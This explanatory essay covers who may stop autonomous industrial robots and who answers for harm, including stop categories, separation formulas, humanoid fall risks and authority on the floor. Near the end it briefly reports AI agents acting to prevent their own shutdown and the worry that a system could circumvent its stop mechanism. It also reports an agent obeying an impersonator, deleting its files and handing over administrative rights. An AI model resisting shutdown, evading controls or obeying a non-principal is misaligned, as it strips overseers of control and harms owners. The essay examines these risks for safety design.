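# Who may stop an autonomous industrial robot, and who answers when it causes harm

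## The machines, the people around them and the question of authority

An autonomous industrial system is a machine that chooses its own physical actions at work, within limits people set, without a command for each action. Examples include mobile robots that carry parts through a car plant, robot arms that work out how to grip an unfamiliar part, driverless trucks in mines and some of the control systems in process plants. People have always needed a way to stop industrial machinery. For most of its history, the person who stopped a machine had also started it and stood next to it, so there was little to dispute. The person who started an autonomous machine may not be beside it, the person monitoring it may be in another building, and a company in another country may have changed its software the night before. Who may stop it, and who answers when it injures someone or ruins a shift's output,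 then depends on what people decided beforehand, and they may not have decided.

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on robots and AI in critical infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) warn that handing operational decisions to autonomous systems makes it unclear how responsibility is divided among designers, operators, owners and the system itself. A robot cannot talk to an inspector or pay compensation, so in practice the uncertainty is about how to divide responsibility among the many people and firms involved.

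### A robot on a live line

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a mobile robot brings bins of door parts to a running assembly line. One night the vendor sends out a new version of the software that steers it. The next morning the robot begins to stop short of its station, back away and approach again at a new angle, and on its latest try it brushes a rack. A worker fitting doors a few metres away sees this, but she did not start the robot and has no screen that shows what it is trying to do. Across the site, a supervisor, the person who oversees autonomous machines and can intervene, has twenty such robots on his display. He can pause this one or send it elsewhere, but he sees a delivery in progress that is running slightly late.

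The manufacturer built the vehicle. The software supplier, which may be a different company, wrote or trained the program that drives it. Some makers of humanoid robots already divide the work this way. Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* describes a partnership in which Leju Robotics does the design and software while Dongfang Precision builds the machines. The integrator combined robots, racks, chargers, software and safeguards into a working installation, and drew the routes. The employer runs the plant and decided that people and robots would share this aisle.

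The operator runs a machine or process from beside it or from a control room. Here, the operator runs the assembly line and will soon be short of doors if the robot stays parked across the aisle. A maintenance worker will later open the robot up and so work closer to its moving parts than anyone else. An inspector, from the state or a body that certifies equipment, usually comes before the installation starts up or after something has gone wrong, and is almost never in the aisle during an incident.

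The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, already distinguishes between the maker of a robot and the integrator, the firm that puts it to use. It has two parts, and ISO (2025) describes the first as covering robots "as partly completed machinery". An arm with nothing on the end of it has no task yet, and the integrator adds most of what could hurt someone (the gripper, the sharp panel it holds, the place where a person reaches in). Part 2 covers that stage, and The Robot Report notes its emphasis on risk assessment. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, which gives an industry view, the 2025 revision also separates the robot application from the robot cell, whereas the 2011 version referred to robot systems and left the parts, the intended use and the safeguarding implied.

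The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), written to replace the Machinery Directive of 2006, also provides for a remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery. According to CEMA, the European association of farm-machinery makers, the machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop and restart it. EU-OSHA (2025) explains that the regulation's requirements fall on manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain, such as importers. A manufacturer must therefore make supervision possible, but the employer determines whether a competent person is watching at any given time.

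### Four layers of control

"The robot's software" is several pieces of software and equipment, often from several firms, and it matters a lot which of them went wrong.

A learned controller is control software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written out in full. In the door-line robot, it takes in camera and scanner data and outputs a speed and direction many times a second. In an arm, it might output joint speeds or forces. The manoeuvre of backing away and trying a new angle came from training, so there may be no single line of code to correct.

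The machine controller below it is a conventional program that converts commands such as "half a metre per second, slightly left" into motor currents. It also rejects commands outside fixed limits, for instance a turn too sharp for the load.

The safety controller is separate, verified equipment that can stop the machine whatever its main program commands. It typically has its own scanners and a short list of conditions. If a person comes too close, it triggers a protective stop, a halt that requires no one's decision. Engineers keep it simple because they have to be able to check everything it might do, which nobody can yet do for a large learned controller. Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the standards bodies, which discusses this arrangement of placing safety functions without AI around equipment that AI controls.

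Fleet software, the top layer, assigns jobs, plans routes and keeps robots from blocking each other. The supervisor's pause command usually travels through this software over the plant's ordinary wireless network, so it is a much weaker safeguard than the red button on the robot's side, even if both are labelled "stop".

None of the system's layers identified the problem in this incident, which was how the learned controller moved the robot toward the station. The robot was slow and nobody stood in its path, so it stayed within the safety controller's limits. Each motor command was within range, and the fleet software registered only a late delivery. The only person in the building who noticed the problem was a woman fitting doors, who knew what a normal delivery looks like. A safety controller guards against a list of dangers that somebody foresaw, and that list doesn't include a robot simply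 behaving strangely.

### Why a fence used to settle most of this

A traditional industrial robot is an arm bolted to the floor inside a fence. It repeats a fixed path, and opening the gate stops it. The fence keeps people from being hit and also marks out whose machine it is, since each cell has one operator and one panel with a stop button. Because every cycle is the same, anything unusual is a fault that anyone can see.

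Removing the fence and adding learned control are separate changes, though people often discuss them as one. A mobile robot that follows hand-written rules is still predictable, but it drives through the work areas of a dozen people who have no formal connection to it, and the person nearest to it is seldom its operator. An arm with a learned controller may never leave its cell, but it routinely varies its movements, so a bystander can't easily tell a useful adjustment from the start of a failure. The door-line robot works without a fence and uses learned control.

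Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, a survey with two co-authors from Siemens, divide control methods into five levels. At the first, a robot follows fixed trajectories, and at the second it adjusts parameters from sensor readings. The third covers learned systems built for one problem on one hardware setup. The fourth covers "foundation" models, which developers pretrain broadly and adapt to new tasks with little engineering. The fifth is a generalist that picks up a new task from an instruction or a demonstration. The survey places the field at the fourth level and lists robust adaptation during operation among the things still missing. If a robot behaves differently today from yesterday, then, it is probably because someone changed its software or something in its surroundings changed, rather than because it learned something overnight.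 This matters for responsibility because in either of the likely cases there is somebody to ask.

### Able to, allowed to, answerable for

Being able to stop a robot, being allowed to stop it and having to answer for what it did are three different things. Capacity means having a working button or data link within reach, some sign that something is wrong, and enough time to act. Authority is permission, and sometimes a duty, to use that capacity. Managers who have thought about authority will have written down the plant's decision rights, the recorded assignment of who may stop, override, restart, bypass or change a machine. To override a machine is to give an instruction that takes precedence over its own decision, such as "go round the other way", without necessarily stopping it. To bypass is to disable a safeguard deliberately, usually for a limited time. Accountability is the duty to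 explain and answer for what happened. Liability is the narrower legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty.

On the door line, capacity and authority lie with different people. The worker has the capacity to stop the robot, because its emergency stop button overrides everything else it does and she could reach it in three steps. But suppose the plant's procedure reserves the decision to the supervisor, because a stopped robot in that aisle halts the line. The supervisor then has the authority but not much capacity, since his display does not show the rack and his command fails if the wireless link drops. The vendor may have more capacity than either of them, because it could withdraw last night's version from every robot it has sold, but it has no authority over production in this plant unless a contract grants it. The inspector will want to talk first to the plant manager, who was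 in a meeting.

Ono (2026), the founder of a Japanese company, links the first two in the opinion piece *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI*: "Capability without decision rights is symbolic". Ono adds that rights without a usable interface are ineffective. The second claim fits the supervisor. The first seems to need correcting, because the worker's button will cut the robot's motion whether or not she had permission. A lack of authority instead makes her hesitate, or walk off to find someone. Ono recognises this and calls for ways to escalate a problem that do not penalise the worker who acts.

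Ono also divides authority by level. Executives decide what the company will never delegate to an algorithm. Engineers and managers turn that into stop rules, control over changes and a safe state for each machine, which is the condition in which, once halted, it no longer threatens people. Frontline workers hold the right to intervene. The piece is a proposal without cases or data, but it is fairly good on where the door-line problem arose. Ono notes that a change of model can alter motion paths and safety margins, and in the invented plant no engineer or manager had asked what the overnight update would do to the approach to station four.

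### Approval, supervision, or neither

A person's capacity also depends on when the system involves them. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish three arrangements. In human-in-the-loop, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. In human-on-the-loop, it acts while a person watches and can interrupt. In human-out-of-the-loop, it works without routine supervision inside fixed limits, with fallbacks for failures. They add human-in-command, where people set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds. They consider the difference between approval and supervision crucial. A decision that needs approval can't go ahead without the human's consent, while a supervised one goes ahead unless the human intervenes.

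The difference between approving a manoeuvre and being able to interrupt it also affects accountability. Someone who approved a manoeuvre made a choice and can fairly be asked about it, but someone who failed to interrupt one may not have seen it because they were watching another robot.

Approval is the safer option for rare, serious actions, but it scales badly. If each of the supervisor's twenty robots asked permission once every three minutes, he would get a request every nine seconds and would soon be granting them without proper checks. Supervision is limited by his reaction time. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers three metres in the two seconds he might take to notice and react, so the safety controller, rather than the supervisor, has to protect anyone who steps into its path. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve unsupervised operation for routine work and for cases where people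 are physically too slow, such as balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds.

These arrangements apply to particular actions more than to types of machine, and Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to switch between them or run several at once. The door-line robot might make its normal trips with no one watching closely, call on the supervisor when it runs late, and need approval before it leaves its marked route. Recording only that the robot has human oversight is therefore not enough, because it doesn't show which arrangement applies to each action.

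### How many machines, and how autonomous

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) reports that the world's factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over double the number seven years before. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year. China accounted for 354,000 of those, or 59%, and the United States came second with almost 38,500, just ahead of Japan. The Federation, the industry's international association, forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 employees, but South Korea has 1,066 (International Federation of Robotics, 2026).

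The five million figure includes machines that are not autonomous, such as a welding arm that has repeated one path since its installation, and the Federation's announcement does not break the total down by method of control. Mobile transport robots are counted separately. The Federation's release on service robots, carried as Notimérica's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), reports 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025, up 21%. That figure covers only a sample of 238 suppliers and is not projected to the whole industry, so the true number is probably higher, but it also includes robots that do delivery work outside factories. Even so, machines like the one on the door line are long past the trial stage. According to the same release, renting has become the dominant business model for service robots in the United States, so the robot in the aisle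 may not belong to the employer.

Learned control of robot arms is much less mature. Kube and colleagues checked 324 models capable of handling objects against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, real-time operation and cost of integration. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to do well in just one narrow area. A language model did much of the grading, with checks against expert judgement. Because the grading rules were conservative, a low score may partly reflect what developers left out of their papers, but the scores would have to be very wrong for the models to be ready for industrial use.

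Humanoid robots attract most of the attention but make up a tiny share of the machines. In its release, the Federation reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025 for commercial and professional use. It says most current applications are still specialised and often need a human to steer the robot remotely. A robot steered this way is hardly autonomous, and its "supervisor" is closer to a driver.

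The most-cited evidence that humanoids can do real factory work comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech report, the robot Figure 02 worked there for eleven months and more than 1,250 hours, and loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts, roughly one every 50 seconds. It did only that task, in a space that people had prepared for it and monitored. *Del prototipo a la fábrica*, in the Argentine newspaper La Opinión, describes assembly and inspection alongside human teams, but it also attributes the eleven months to the successor model, Figure 03, and the narrower Czech account is more believable. Figure 03 now does a harder job at the same plant, picking loose components out of large containers and sorting them into carts in assembly order, according to Soha's *Các hãng xe lớn đẩy mạnh ứng dụng robot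 hình người*. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) still describes BMW's work there and in Leipzig as testing, and Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that the robots remain slower than people.

Other carmakers are at a similar stage or an earlier one. Mercedes-Benz is testing Apptronik's Apollo for moving materials in Berlin. Hyundai plans to start using Boston Dynamics' Atlas in 2028. Renault, which runs 11,000 conventional robots, wants ten humanoids in operation by the end of 2026 and 350 by the end of 2027, but concedes that human dexterity remains irreplaceable. La Opinión reports that Tesla has begun producing its Optimus but is keeping this year's units in-house for tests and data collection.

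UBTECH's new factory in Liuzhou, China, can make 10,000 humanoids a year, according to NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026). That is more than the Federation counted in sales worldwide in 2025. UBTECH already uses some of its own humanoids there for loading, palletising and moving materials. If buyers take up even part of that capacity, many plants will have to decide who may stop a humanoid before anyone on the floor has much experience recognising when one is about to go wrong.

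## How a robot is stopped, and why stopping is not always safe

A robot keeps moving for a time after a worker presses its red stop button. The button opens an electrical circuit, which designers normally wire so that a broken cable has the same effect as a press. The safety controller detects the open circuit and signals the motor drives. The motors or brakes then have to bring the machine and whatever it is carrying to a halt.

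The delay before a robot stops hardly matters when the robot is fenced off, because nobody is within reach. On the door line, the delay determines how close to the robot a person can safely work. Some machines are most dangerous after they stop, or because of the way they stop.

### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. A category 0 stop is "stopping by immediate removal of power" (IEC 60204-1, quoted in Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). In a category 1 stop, the control system brings the machine to a standstill under power and then removes the power. In a category 2 stop, the control system also brings the machine to a standstill but leaves the power on.

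The great advantage of a category 0 stop is that it needs very little to work. But an arm without power cannot steer. The *Glossary* from Universal Robots, a large maker of robot arms, explains that each joint brakes as fast as it can and that the arm may leave its programmed path. The tool at the end can therefore swing somewhere the program would never have sent it. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path as it slows, but it relies on the drives for a little longer. The manual for one ABB controller, in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, says the motors brake the arm for about one second before the controller cuts their power.

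wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's reference page, allows categories 0 and 1 for shutting down in danger and rules out category 2, which it reserves for a change of operating mode. A machine that stands still with its motors live is one software fault away from moving again. Which stops a given machine needs depends on its risk assessment, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*.

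### Emergency, protective and normal stops

The categories do not specify who or what triggers the stop. ISO 13850 governs emergency stops. Perez quotes its two central requirements, that a person must be able to start the stop with "a single human action" and that the stop must override the machine's other functions. A confirmation screen or a password would violate the first requirement, and a program that finished a delivery before stopping the robot would violate the second.

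The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, names three stopping functions: the emergency stop, the protective stop and the normal stop. On the door-line robot, the red button triggers an emergency stop, and the scanner triggers a protective stop when a person approaches. A normal stop is for routine halts, such as at the end of a shift. The supervisor's pause command is at best a normal stop.

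A performance level grades how dependably a safety function works, from "a" (lowest) to "e" (highest). The 2011 edition generally required safety-related control functions to reach level d, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The 2025 edition largely replaces that rule with a default level for each function, which a designer may change after a more thorough risk assessment. The default is c for the emergency stop, which a person triggers with the red button, and d for the protective stop, which the scanner triggers automatically. The higher level for the protective stop seems right, since people rely on the scanner every time they walk past the robot and may never need the button.

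IBF Solutions, a German-speaking machinery compliance firm, reports that the committee wanted a normal stop partly so that workers could halt a robot safely, without it releasing its load, and would not use the emergency stop for routine stops. Both parts of ISO 10218:2025 became harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that follows them is now presumed to meet the legal safety requirements they cover.

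### How much room a stop needs

One way to let people and robots share a floor is to measure the distance between them continuously and stop the robot before the gap gets too small. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. The smallest acceptable gap is the protective separation distance:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Smallest safe distance between the person and the robot's nearest dangerous moving part | to be calculated |
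| v_h | Speed at which the person approaches | 1.6 m/s |
| v_r | Speed at which the robot approaches the person | 1.0 m/s |
| T_r | Reaction time, from detection to the start of braking | 0.1 s |
| T_s | Stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill | 0.3 s |
| B | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion distance, or how far part of a body can get past the sensor's boundary before the sensor registers it | 0.3 m, including Z |
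| Z | Error in the measured positions of the person and the robot | included in C |

The person walks at 1.6 m/s for the 0.4 s the robot takes to react and stop, covering 0.64 m. The robot travels 0.10 m at full speed during its reaction time and another 0.15 m while braking. Adding 0.3 m for the sensors' limits brings the total to 1.19 m.

The equation comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on robots that work alongside people. ISO has since moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2:2025, which a designer would now use. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) and *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) give the 2016 equation as a sum of the same contributions, with slightly different symbols and separate errors for the person's position and the robot's. The short version is an approximation that holds, according to *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture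 for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), if the robot keeps a constant speed during the reaction time and then slows at a constant rate. The 0.15 m in the example fits that assumption, because a robot that slows evenly from 1.0 m/s to zero over 0.3 seconds averages 0.5 m/s.

The separation needed between a person and a robot varies across published cases. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a small UR3 arm moving at 0.5 m/s with a stopping time of 0.4 seconds. In *Safe physical HRI*, the arm took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop, and the person's walking alone accounted for 0.85 m. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives 0.236 m for a fast-reacting arm at 5 m/s, before adding the intrusion distance and the error in the person's position. That last figure looks optimistic because it allows only 5 cm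 for braking, while an arm that slowed evenly from 5 m/s over the stated 0.1 seconds would travel 25 cm.

The standard assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s when the person's actual speed isn't measured. The designer can't do much about how fast people walk, but can change the robot's speed. If the robot in the worked example halves its speed and brakes equally hard, its stopping time also halves and the distance falls from 1.19 m to 0.79 m, mostly because the person has less time to walk. This is why many systems slow a robot as somebody approaches and stop it fully only if they come closer.

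Now suppose that a person has to press the button, and takes 1.5 seconds to notice the danger, decide and press. That time is an assumption, and probably an optimistic one for somebody fitting doors. With 1.5 seconds as T_r, the walking term becomes 2.88 m, the robot covers 1.5 m before it starts to brake, and the total is 4.83 m. (Adding back the 0.1 seconds the machine takes to respond makes it 5.09 m.) Few factory aisles are that wide. A person and a robot 1.19 m apart, closing at a combined 2.6 m/s, meet in under half a second, about a second before anyone presses the button.

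Protection against collisions at close range therefore has to be automatic. Even a trained, alert person cannot react within a tenth of a second, and the person most at risk may have her back to the robot. An emergency stop button is still useful for dangers that develop over several seconds and for ones the scanner cannot recognise, such as a robot that has begun to push a rack.

### When the stop is the danger

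Stopping a robot may be unsafe when it is holding a suspended load. A gripper that holds a steel panel by vacuum or with an electromagnet lets go when it loses power, so an emergency stop that cuts power to the gripper as well as the motors drops the panel. Designers can prevent this with a separate power supply for the gripper or with spring-closed jaws. A load hanging from a cable is harder to deal with because it keeps swinging after the machine above it has stopped.

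Stopping a robot can also prolong an injury. ISO 10218-2 distinguishes contact that pushes a body part, which can move away, from contact that clamps it. If a robot arm has clamped someone's hand against a fixture, stopping the arm keeps the hand trapped, so someone has to be able to move the arm with its motors off. ISO 10218-1 has a clause on movement without drive power. A mobile robot can also create a danger by stopping, for example across a fire exit. A hazard analysis by Amazon Robotics lists a robot's inability to move as a hazard and links it to injury as well as lost production.

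The process industries have the longest experience of dangerous stops. A chemical reactor may hold material that is hot, under pressure and still reacting, and Perez explains that an abrupt halt can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. If a stirred tank's contents give off heat, the operators or the automatic system would typically close the feed valve first and leave the cooling pump and stirrer running until the reaction died down. The tank might not reach a safe state until several hours after the decision to stop. Cutting power to the whole unit would stop the cooling while the reaction continued.

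Engineers plan the order of such a shutdown in advance and build it into several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms first. If a measurement such as temperature or pressure crosses a set limit, a safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, logic and shutdown valves, takes the plant to a defined safe state without waiting for the operators. Relief valves and physical containment handle what these two layers fail to stop. Perez notes that the dominant practice in the industry is for shutdown valves to move to their safe positions when power or signal is lost, though the standard, IEC 61511, does not require it.

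A power failure can put a process plant into a safe state, provided that someone has decided what each valve should do when the power goes. Nobody has yet found an equivalent for two-legged robots.

### Robots that fall over

A humanoid robot stays upright only because its control system keeps adjusting the forces in its legs. A category 0 stop ends these adjustments, so the robot can fall. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an article written from a vendor's perspective, uses the example of a 150-pound (68 kg) machine and warns that the fall may be worse than the hazard that prompted the stop. The separation formula assumes that a stopped robot stays where it is, but a humanoid 1.7 m tall can land on somebody 1.5 m away.

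One compromise is to stiffen the joints so that the robot sinks slowly. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures*, from the manual of a legged robot, describes a button that puts every joint into "High Damping". The robot then resists outside forces, ignores commands and may settle to the floor. The manual advises users to allow a stopping distance of up to about 1 m on flat ground and more on slopes. In the worked example, a stopping distance of 1 m instead of 0.15 m would push the separation distance past 2 m, even if the stopping time stayed the same. The manual also warns that pressing the button needlessly can add risk because the robot loses controlled stability. A worker who presses it on a mere suspicion therefore takes a risk that she wouldn't take on the door line.

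The other approach is to keep the power on and have the robot keep its balance as it comes to a halt. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), an emergency stop hands control to a fixed fallback program meant to keep the robot upright and bring it to a safe final posture. This will probably work if the robot has both feet planted, but it may fail if the robot is in mid-stride and leaning out with a heavy box. Nobody can calculate the outcome exactly for a machine with so many joints and changing contacts with the ground, so the researchers train a neural network in simulation to predict it. Their monitor can also run before anyone presses the emergency stop and intervene while a safe stop is still possible.

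*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) uses predictions from two estimators to determine what the stop button does. One learns from the recorded outcomes of the stopping program, so it reflects how that program performs in practice. The other uses the robot's physical state to estimate whether it can reach a stable halt without falling. The robot attempts the stop only if both indicate that it is feasible. Otherwise it goes straight to a damped fall, on the reasoning that a soft fall is better than a failed attempt to stay standing.

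This is sensible engineering, but it makes the outcome of an emergency stop depend on a trained network's estimate. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) shows how far this is from certification. It places a humanoid behind a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone breaks them, and calculates the distance S with a simpler formula from ISO 13855, S = K·T + C. K is a fixed approach speed, 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. T is the total time to stop, and C depends on the smallest object the curtain can detect.

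The stopping time, T, is hard to determine for a humanoid because it depends on the balancing software and on where the robot is in its stride, so the researchers could only use the worst time they measured. Each extra second of stopping time requires another 1.6 m of empty floor in front of a walking person, not counting any movement by the robot. The robot might also walk towards the curtain, adding its own speed to the person's, so the researchers restricted its route and speed. They claim that established methods can evaluate the curtain and the control cabinet, but they do not claim this for the robot's own reaction.

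A large empty zone would also defeat much of the purpose of buying a humanoid. An industry expert interviewed in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* points out that a humanoid is worth having because it goes out and touches things, which is hard to reconcile with a safety principle of never touching anything.

### The draft standard for balancing robots

No published ISO safety standard covers balancing robots in industry. BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the British standards body's copy of the original proposal, reviews the standards that might apply. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes balancing robots. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not address industrial settings. Yet the proposal says such robots already work in industrial facilities.

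ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. By June 2026 it had reached consultation on a committee draft, stage 30.20 in ISO's numbering. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, and any number of arms, and the standard applies to them in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part, on integrating such robots into a working installation, is to follow.

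The draft does not cover robots whose speed and direction are solely under a human's remote control, although a humanoid steered this way falls over just as easily as an autonomous one. It also leaves out hazards from underground use, from corrosive or explosive atmospheres, and from handling loads such as molten metal or acids, so it would give limited help to a mine, refinery or foundry that wanted a humanoid for its most hazardous jobs.

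Work on the standard is moving quickly for a project of this kind. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, estimates in the same article that the standard will be published around May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, the ISO text still faces a wider comment period and a vote, so it may change a good deal.

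Novanta, a supplier that sits on the working group, also reports that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to reach them. That would allow methods like the learned fallback, but somebody will have to judge, product by product, whether a particular way of falling is safe enough. Until 2028 at the earliest, a plant that buys a humanoid has to make that judgement with its supplier, without a dedicated ISO standard. *Physical AI Safety*, a trade article (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), recommends defining in advance the approved states in which an autonomous robot may end up when it loses permission to continue, which a plant could do today.

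### Putting limits on a learned controller

The safety controller compares the robot's speed, position and distance from the nearest person with fixed limits, and slows or stops the robot if it is about to cross one. In the worked example, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s must already be slowing when a person is 1.1 m away. This check doesn't depend on why the learned controller commanded a higher speed. The limit also remains valid after an overnight update to the learned controller, as long as the update doesn't change the brakes, the load or the safety controller.

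In some tests, AI agents have acted to prevent their own shutdown, and Perez warns that a system may work out how a stop mechanism operates and get around it. A stop must therefore not depend on the cooperation of the model it halts. Even a separate safety controller can be vulnerable, however, because it usually runs on software too. Perez describes malware, later named Triton, that was discovered in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers built it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

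*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design. Negri heads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics and presented the work at a workshop at MIT. The design starts from a warehouse robot that travels among people at up to 2.0 m/s and uses a neural network to interpret data from its laser scanner and camera. At this starting point, the robot's local safety logic can only let it carry on or trigger an emergency stop, and the human operator receives periodic logs.

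Negri analysed this design with STPA, a method that looks for unsafe or missing commands even when no part has failed. Many of the resulting scenarios involve no broken component. In one, a site runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and the processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. If a person and a robot are approaching each other at full speed, the extra delay adds 0.57 m to the distance required by the separation formula. In another, a change of lighting lowers the network's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months and no alarm sounds. These are constructed cases, not recorded accidents, but a safety logic with two settings would miss gradual problems of this kind.

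The proposed remedy is a runtime safety supervisor, a layer of software between the human operator and the robot's navigation system. It has three parts. A monitor checks for sensor data unlike the network's training data, slow drift, delays and failing sensors. A state predictor estimates risk by simulating the robot a short time ahead. A decision engine then chooses a proportionate response, which may be to change the robot's mode, reduce its speed or trigger an emergency stop. Each safety command requires an acknowledgement within 10 milliseconds, and the engine resends it up to three times if none arrives. In the original design, radio interference could block a stop command without the robot or the operator detecting the loss.

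A major limitation of the supervisor is that it cannot detect people. That remains the job of the neural network, which Negri requires to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios. A network could meet that target and still miss a thousand of them. The stop command must go out within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases, but this time is measured from when the network detects a person, so the limit doesn't cover anyone it misses. In one listed scenario, the network misjudges staff who wear yellow vests because its training data did not match conditions in the warehouse. The monitor may catch this if the images are unfamiliar enough, and it then has up to two seconds to slow the robot to 0.5 m/s. A robot that started at 2.0 m/s could travel more than two metres in that time.

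One of the distance rules requires the robot to stay further from any person than its braking distance. Read literally, this leaves out the distance the person walks while the robot stops, which was the largest item in the worked example. An independent safety scanner that stops the robot for any object in its field, without trying to classify it, would detect much of what the network misses. It would also stop the robot for every stray box, and Negri lists needless stops among the unsafe commands.

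Negri's slides describe the design of the new architecture as satisfying all eight safety requirements. In March 2026, though, the analysis, design and simulation were still under way, and Amazon had not yet scheduled the first pilot, which would run ten robots for 30 days.

On the door line, such a supervisor might have predicted the scrape against the rack a moment before it happened. It would probably have missed the earlier odd approaches, because it does not check for changes in how the robot selects its movements.

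## Who may order a stop

The worker fitting doors noticed the robot's odd approaches, which none of the plant's equipment could detect, and she was three steps from a button that would have stopped it. Whether she was entitled to press it depends on the plant's procedures and on the law, which varies by country and even by industry. California gives oil-refinery workers a say in shutdowns that car-plant workers in the state don't have. US inspectors can order people out of a dangerous part of a mine, but must go to court to stop a robot in a factory.

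### Four questions about a stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, thinks the phrase "kill switch" leaves out most of the problem, because somebody still has to decide who may use the switch and when. He asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine. What can people stop, how fast and with what side effects? Who may stop it, and against whose objection? What evidence is enough to justify a stop? Whose knowledge counts?

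On a factory floor, a worker's knowledge can easily fail to count as evidence. A report that "it's coming in crooked" might be enough to halt deliveries when it comes from a robot technician, but be dismissed when it comes from someone who fits doors.

Perez asks these questions about an escalator, a process plant, a railway and an AI agent. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as files, accounts and outside services. Its deployer is the firm that uses it.

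| Case | What people can stop | Who may stop it | Evidence needed | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and fairly safely | Anyone present | A hazard they can see | Anyone's |
| Process plant | The process, in stages, because an abrupt halt is dangerous | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Thresholds that technical standards and licences set in advance | That of certified experts and officials |
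| Railway | A train, with effects on the others nearby | Passengers can raise an alarm; drivers and controllers can act on it or stop a train themselves | Rulebook triggers for each role | Passengers' and staff's |
| AI agent | Parts of a system that several firms run | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the firm's own judgement | Split among developer, deployer and user |

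Permission to stop a machine doesn't ensure that people will stop it, even in what should be an easy case, such as an escalator. Early one morning in February 2026, an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, trapped a man who had fallen at the bottom. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. In July the same escalator trapped a second rider, and somebody used the stop button within about two minutes. Between the two incidents, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders to press the buttons. Riders had the same permission both times, but two incidents can't show that the campaign made the difference.

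Publicizing a stop button can also encourage misuse. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would injure riders with sudden stops. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. A plant manager faces the same choice when deciding what to tell new staff about a robot's red stop button.

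An AI agent, by contrast, has no body on which to mount a stop button. Its model only produces text, and ordinary programs turn that text into actions, so people can halt it by revoking the programs' passwords or cutting their connections. Different firms may hold those controls. Perez also describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A remote stop therefore needs some check on who is sending it, although the same check would defeat the purpose of a physical emergency button.

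### Whether authority really fragments

Perez argues mainly that the authority to stop a system is divided among more parties as the system spreads across more firms and places. Whoever has the legal power to halt an AI agent may lack the technical means. The person who first sees the danger may have neither, and the firm that profits while the agent runs has little incentive to stop it. Much of this is true of the door line, where the supervisor could order a stop but had a poor view, and the worker who could see well lacked that authority.

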